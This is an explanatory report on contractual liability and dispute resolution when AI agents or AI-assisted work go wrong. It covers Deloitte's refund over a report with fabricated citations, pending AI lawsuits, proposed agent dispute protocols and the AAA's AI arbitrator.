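Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (March 2026) points out that vendors of generative AI usually disclaim liability for the accuracy of its output, but an AI agent's output is the completed process, which is what the client wants to buy. The firm suggests that the vendor run the agent itself and sell the result as a service, rather than rent the client a tool.

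Even a provider that promises a result will usually limit how much it can owe. Morgan Lewis suggests keeping ordinary defects under the contract's general cap, with correction or a second attempt as the first remedy, and setting separate or higher caps for matters such as confidentiality and data protection. Suppose the shop's provider caps its liability at the $6,000 price. If the broken checkout costs the shop $400 a day for 20 days and the repair costs $900, the total loss is $8,900, and the shop would bear $2,900 of it.

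### Deloitte's refund

The best-documented recent dispute over AI errors in paid work involved Deloitte, whose staff used AI tools rather than an AI agent working on its own, and it ended without a court case. In December 2024 the Australian government hired the firm to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

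Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. On August 22 a journalist told the department in charge, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, that an academic had found serious errors in it. Emails and letters that the department released (DEWR, 2025) show that the report cited two books attributed to a legal scholar, who confirmed that neither existed, and an article attributed to another scholar that appeared not to exist. Paoli (2025) reported that the report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

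In a September 2 letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) explained how the errors arose. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, after giving it a full list of sources. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

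Deloitte wrote that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. The department replied that Deloitte had apologized for badly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI as the cause. The department asked for a corrected report and the return of the final installment, A$97,587.11, because that payment depended on a final report that met professional quality standards.

Deloitte delivered the corrected report on September 26 and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologized and acknowledged that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. CFO Dive confirmed the refund, which was about 22 percent of the contract price.

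The department took the amount from the payment schedule, and its letter did not estimate what the errors had cost. A court might have awarded less, since Deloitte corrected the report and the department kept it. Because it paid in stages, the department could demand a sum without having to put a value on its damaged reputation. The department was also fortunate that the errors included a nonexistent book, which anyone could look for in a library catalog, whereas an outsider could not easily have checked Deloitte's analysis of the computer code.

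### Lawsuits that are still allegations

Several larger claims reached the courts in 2026:

- Ferrarin (2026), in *Health System Says AI Co. Botched $32M Software Project*, reports that a Catholic health system sued a San Francisco technology company in April. It alleges that the company failed to combine its data on one platform, in breach of a service agreement with a projected value of $32 million.
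- In May, Chaac Pizza Northeast, which runs Pizza Hut restaurants, sued Pizza Hut in the Texas Business Court. Gizmodo's *Pizza Hut Franchisee Sues Over AI Delivery System* reports that Chaac blames an AI delivery system it was forced to use for late deliveries, falling sales and more than $100 million in losses. The system came from a company that Pizza Hut's parent had bought in 2021, so this is a dispute within a franchise and not with an outside provider.
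- Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes a July lawsuit in California. The owner relied on defective confidentiality agreements and alleges that OpenAI misrepresented how reliable ChatGPT's legal advice was.

These are one side's allegations, and none has yet led a court to set a rule about unfinished agent work. Judgments on such work still seem rare, probably partly because these disputes are new. Liability caps and private settlements also keep cases away from judges. The decided cases closest to the shop's situation concern a chatbot's promise, as in the Air Canada case, or ordinary software, as in Marquette's.

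### Three other ways to decide

A dispute over a few thousand dollars rarely justifies a full trial. Kotecha's Agentic Dispute Protocol, from October 2025, is one proposal for a faster procedure, and Stone's Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (*ADRP*, 2026), revised in September, is another. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anybody can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Neither is a standard, and Kotecha's draft was due to expire in April 2026. Kotecha and Stone also have a commercial interest in their proposals, since Kotecha's company runs a service built on his protocol and Stone's company would choose the arbitrators.

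The third procedure already exists. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers private arbitration, offers an "AI arbitrator" for documents-only construction disputes between two parties.

| | Agentic Dispute Protocol | Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol | AAA's AI arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A panel of people, AI systems or both | A program for technical claims; otherwise an AI panel for small sums and people above $1,000 | A human arbitrator, who starts from an AI draft |
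| Evidence | Signed logs, contracts, messages, financial records and expert reports | The signed record of the agent's actions, the acceptance criteria and up to 20 files | Written arguments, exhibits and legal authorities |
| Remedies | Money, or whatever the chosen method allows | Release, refund or division of the money in escrow | An arbitration award |
| Appeal | No procedure of its own | One appeal, to five arbitrators | Courts can set an award aside on narrow grounds |

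Kotecha leaves the legal method to the parties, who can choose arbitration, mediation or a decision by a technical expert. In his sample case, one company claims $5,000 because another's service took more than 200 milliseconds to respond, and logs with 15,000 entries show the response times. Version A would suit this procedure because an expert could count the missing photographs and apply a price, but an argument over the look of the home page would not suit it. A business that leaves its agent to handle the messages also risks having the service decide the case by default if nobody responds by the deadline.

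#### Proof of what an agent did

Stone mainly argues that earlier designs for payments between agents treat proof of an agent's actions as proof that it did what the contract required. The protocol uses a chain of signed records, each containing the hash of the one before, so altering any record breaks the chain. Such a chain could prove that the shop's agent copied 2,000 listings and ran a test at 3:10 p.m., but not that the test checked the right thing or that the home page looks professional.

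Stone therefore has a program decide whether somebody has altered the records, whether the agent's authority had expired, or whether the agent exceeded the limits of its order. Arbitrators decide complaints about poor quality, ambiguous instructions, or work that meets the written criteria but is unfit for its purpose. Only the people or businesses behind the agents can file a claim, although an agent can warn its owner that something looks wrong. A ruling overrides the original record without changing it, and later arbitrators must cite earlier rulings on similar orders or explain why they don't apply.

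The distinction is sound, but it leaves the hardest work to whoever writes the criteria. Stone asserts that about 40 percent of cases on Kleros, an online arbitration system, are mainly about ambiguous specifications, though the draft gives no data for this. The design came from a brainstorming session with a panel of nine agents. One dissenter estimated a 25 percent chance that a typical order would contain good enough criteria, and another estimated 35 to 45 percent. The draft is also unclear about what happens when work passes every automatic check. One part allows the dispute to end there, while another lets a buyer complain that compliant work is unfit.

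In Stone's worked example, a small business sends an agent to book a $250 hotel room in "Portland", meaning the city in Oregon, but the agent books one in Portland, Maine. The arbitrators blame the ambiguous order and, without first deciding whose mistake it was, return $175 to the business and leave $75 for the hotel's side. The hotel's side arguably should not lose most of the price, because the business's own agent chose the city and the hotel seems to have supplied the room the agent booked. Under contract law, the hotel could normally keep the price, subject to its cancellation policy, and the business's complaint would be against whoever supplied the agent.

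The fees would also discourage small claims. Filing costs 10 percent of the transaction's value, so the shop would have to post $600 to dispute its $6,000 store. The hotel's customer loses half its fee because it wins only a partial refund. If arbitrators treated the shop the same way in version A, it would recover $300 for the photographs and forfeit $300 of its fee, so it would do better to accept the store as it is or negotiate.

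The protocol allows a partial payment, which the ERC-8183 escrow does not. Arbitrators could send $5,700 to the provider and $300 back to the shop, as a court probably would. But they cannot award more than the escrow holds, so the shop could not recover $8,000 in lost sales. The shop would also have only 14 days to complain, so it could not complain about photographs that disappear a month later. An appeal would cost $900, and the shop would have to file it within 48 hours.

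Stone's draft contradicts itself on what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. Under its table of settings, the buyer gets the money back, but the text recommends keeping it in escrow and appointing new arbitrators, so that nobody can win by overloading the system. The rule in the text is better, and any contract that used the protocol would need to adopt it expressly.

#### A human decision from an AI draft

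The AAA's tool is the most developed of the three, but the shop could not use it because it is for building work. It became available in November 2025, with plans to extend it to other industries and larger claims (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, and its use is voluntary (Mayer Brown, 2025).

AAA's *AI Arbitrator* describes a process in which the parties submit their arguments and documents, the AI summarizes them, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then analyzes the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis, revises the draft as needed, and issues the final award. The parties see the summaries and the final award, but not the AI's analysis or draft.

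The AAA advertises that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35 to 45 percent and reaches decisions 20 to 25 percent faster. Those figures were at first based on little experience. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Once a dispute has begun, a side that expects to lose, or to pay later, has little reason to agree to a faster decision. The paper also notes doubts about how such a tool could judge whether a witness is credible. Those doubts matter less when all the evidence is written.

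American courts can set aside an arbitration award for reasons such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but generally not for errors of law or fact. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award because of overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when there are no obvious mistakes. A losing party that has never seen the AI's draft cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed. A shop and a provider that want a fast AI-assisted decision could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand that both will receive the draft with the final award.
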